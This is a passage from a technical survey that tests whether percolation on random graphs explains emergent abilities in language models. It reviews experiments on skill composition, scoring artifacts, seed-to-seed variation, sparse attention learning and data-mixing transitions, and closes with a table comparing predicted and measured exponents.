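The experiment tests how the transition moves, but the predicted location is far too early. Each step shows the network 128 sentences, about a quarter of which describe an entity, so the network sees 4,000 such sentences in about 126 steps. In a separate estimate, Lubana and colleagues assume that a network has to see a pair at least four times to learn it. That would put the threshold at about 7,300 steps, close to the observed rise. But the number of pairs seen four times grows much faster than the number of steps, so the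 transition should then move roughly as K^0.85, which no longer matches the square root and gives a 2.3-fold delay instead of 1.6-fold.

The most abrupt change in the experiment, the jump in matching verbs, also happened at the same time regardless of the number of descriptive properties, so this percolation model doesn't explain it. The model does apply to the later rise, which was a bend in the curve, as we would expect from a giant component that grows continuously.

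Training on the artificial language is also much simpler than real training. Lubana and colleagues could calculate √(EK) because they chose the graph themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the entities, properties and valid pairs in natural text. In the percolation model, the network can also follow paths of any length. Many of the paths are long just above the threshold, and a two-layer transformer like the one in the experiment may not be able to follow them.

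### A larger network that learns a graph from its prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a square grid and took a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They gave the model the resulting list and measured how much probability it assigned to valid next words.

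This probability rose slowly as the list got longer, then faster after a certain length. Shortly before that length, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words had moved close together, so that a plot of them looked like the grid. The length at which the rise sped up increased with grid size, following a power law.

Park and colleagues suggest percolation as a possible explanation but call the analogy "still loose". Their grids are small, and they note that a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold. A power law is also weak evidence, since under almost any explanation the model would need a longer list to see all of a larger grid. The steps of a random walk always form a single connected path, so the edges in the prompt never form separate components that could merge. Any percolation would have to involve the links the model has registered internally.

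A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), found that even when models form the right representation, they often cannot apply it flexibly to other tasks.

### Can language models combine skills?

The skill-graph models predict that language models will become able to combine skills they have rarely or never seen together. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this directly, using 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. In each trial, a model is given k skills and a topic, all chosen at random, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all k skills. Another model grades the answer, and people check some of the grades.

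Most 2023 models did poorly at k = 3, but GPT-4 did reasonably well even at k = 5. There are about 79 million sets of five skills, or 7.9 billion combinations when each is paired with a topic. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers at k = 5 used a combination absent from its training data. Larger models could generally combine more skills, which agrees with Arora and Goyal's theory but doesn't confirm their specific prediction that the number of skills doubles with each tenfold increase in scale.

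These results are evidence that models can combine skills in new ways, but they aren't evidence of percolation. Suppose a model shows each of five requested skills with probability a, independently of the others. It then shows all five with probability a^5, which rises from 3% to 59% as a goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The curve is therefore steep even without percolation. Pairs of skills that a model can use separately but not together would be evidence of missing links.

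*Skill Neologisms* (2026) found the opposite for one pair of skills. It took Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and separately trained a new token for each of two kinds of logical argument that the model used poorly. When a prompt contained both tokens, the model usually produced text that used both kinds of argument, although it had never trained on them together. If links between skills matter here, the model did not need joint examples to form this link.

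*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter model on texts that combine one to three skills, then tests it on up to five, including skills left out of the fine-tuning. This design can distinguish a general ability to combine skills from knowledge of particular combinations. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) varies the number of skills per training example from two to six and reports a "Compositional Threshold". That threshold concerns how complex the examples are, not how densely a graph links the skills.

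### Does the scoring create the jump?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of emergent abilities. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many of the apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability x, the whole answer is right with probability x^10.

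| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 87.5% | 26% |
| 93.75% | 52% |

The error per token halves from each row to the next, but accuracy on complete answers stays near zero and then rises rapidly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such a curve looks more like a jump if we have results for only a few model sizes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), smoother measures, such as the probability of each token, improve predictably over the same range. Plotting scores against the logarithm of scale can also make steady growth look like a sudden late rise.

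The earlier distinction between a sharp event and a continuous size also applies to test scores. The rise in complete answers is real and matters to anyone who needs complete answers, but it doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

One reply is that a smooth measure can miss what a task requires. Lubana and colleagues give the example of 10 + 11. If we score answers by average error per digit, 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten.

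*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar argument about multiple-choice questions. It criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives the first of four options a probability of 70% and the others 10% each on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the options, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it switches to 25% for every option, the score improves to 0.75, but the model is no better at identifying the correct answer. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore have little to do with the ability being tested.

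The same study compares models by their pre-training loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the study found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". The objection therefore explains some jumps but not all. Even Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the tasks with the most pronounced jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained abrupt under their preferred measures.

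### Some runs succeed and others fail

The nearest equivalent of the probability curve f(p) for a network is the share of training runs in which it acquires an ability. We can estimate this share by training the network repeatedly with different random seeds, which set its starting values and the order of its data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes, using 200 seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was an abrupt change at the smallest size that could succeed at all. Networks with two layers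 almost never succeeded, but some with three layers did very well.

They found the same split in pretrained models. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each. They then trained the copies on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or higher, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions.

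The runs still formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. The loss on the training text as a whole formed a single smooth cluster. However, the Qwen runs mostly relearned the answer format, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model first acquires difficult knowledge.

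A single run can therefore jump even if the share of successful runs changes slowly. This resembles a coarse threshold, such as the one for triangles, where the first triangle appears at very different densities in different runs. Qwen2.5-0.5B went from learning the format in very few runs to learning it in all of them as the proportion of MMLU questions rose about fourfold. This doesn't prove that the threshold is coarse, because even a sharp threshold, such as the one for connectivity, can have a wide window in a small system.

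### Searching for the right attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced such jumps to models learning sparse attention patterns. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the training step varied between seeds.

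In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Later in training these copies are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the training time. At the same time, several attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model uses, changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on specific tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

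An artificial task shows why the wait can be long. Each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits out of 16 is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits, and knowing two of the right ones gives no information about the output. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then fell suddenly, each time because the network had found the right inputs for one output bit. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the network's attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

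Here the jump comes from a search in which a partly correct solution brings almost no improvement. The search succeeds at a random time, as in the experiments with many seeds, and no large component of linked skills has to form. The repetition task did need two kinds of attention head to work together, but a requirement for two specific parts would not produce a sharp threshold in a random graph.

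### Smooth loss and limited capacity

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the theory that skills learned suddenly, one by one, add up to a smooth total loss. In its general form, the k-th most common unit of knowledge has frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the loss remaining after a network has learned n units is proportional to n^(−α).

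Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets. They also sorted a language model's predictions into skills using its gradients, which show how each prediction depends on the model's parameters. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law implied by the model's scaling exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later found that the theory is good at predicting how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

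Percolation can also be used to argue that single skills don't appear suddenly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the training data as a percolation system and derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from it. In that theory, networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports an abrupt transition with a different cause. The researchers trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of them at 40%. The transition also appeared in the loss, so it was not an artifact of how recall was scored.

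More repetition didn't help. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none of them. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in Nayak and Varshney's theory that a model learns a link after it appears some fixed number of times.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. Suppose the loss on web text is a constant plus A × M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity. One extra unit of capacity used on web text lowers that loss by about αA × M^(−(α+1)). Using the unit to store a fact instead lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. A model that minimises its total loss therefore stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The invented biographies all appear equally often, so the model starts to store them at about the same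 point.

The loss curve on web text gave α = 0.283, so the threshold frequency should fall as the 1.283 power of model size. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that making a model ten times as large lowers the threshold by a factor of 14 instead of the predicted 19. The quantization model predicts the same law if the number of units a network can hold is proportional to its size, because the rarest unit it learns then has frequency proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The measurement therefore supports both theories without distinguishing between them.

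### Predictions of location and width

Tests of width are rarer than tests of location. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports one for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can answer new ones. The task was arithmetic with remainders after division by a number m, which serves as the system size. The theory, borrowed from the physics of phase transitions, predicts a value of ν and a transition whose width, in rescaled training time, is proportional to m^(−1/ν). Across 350 training runs, the ν that best aligned the curves for different m was close to the predicted value. This is evidence for a transition that narrows as m grows, but not for percolation, because the theory doesn't involve the connectivity of a random graph.

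| Experiment | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues, descriptive properties | Location moves as K^0.5 | About K^0.5 |
| Lubana and colleagues, unscrambling | K^0.5, if percolation alone sets the location | K^1.5 to K^2 |
| Gu and colleagues, biographies | Threshold frequency falls as M^1.283 | M^1.152 |
| *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, grokking | Width shrinks as m^(−1/ν) | Best-fitting ν close to the prediction |
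| Park and colleagues, words on a grid | No specific exponent | A bend that moves as a power of grid size |
| Zhao and colleagues, many seeds | No location or width | Jumps in single runs, a gradual rise in the share that succeed |
| Baherwani and colleagues, Pythia | No location or width | Jumps in single runs at random times |

Only the result in the first row matches a percolation prediction, and the match concerns a bend in the curve for a two-layer network. That result rests on three seeds, which is enough to see the bend move but not to measure a threshold window. Even with 80 seeds, the estimated share of successful runs has a standard error of about six percentage points when half of them succeed. To tell a sharp threshold from a coarse one, researchers would need that many runs at each of several system sizes, which is feasible for toy networks but not for large language models.
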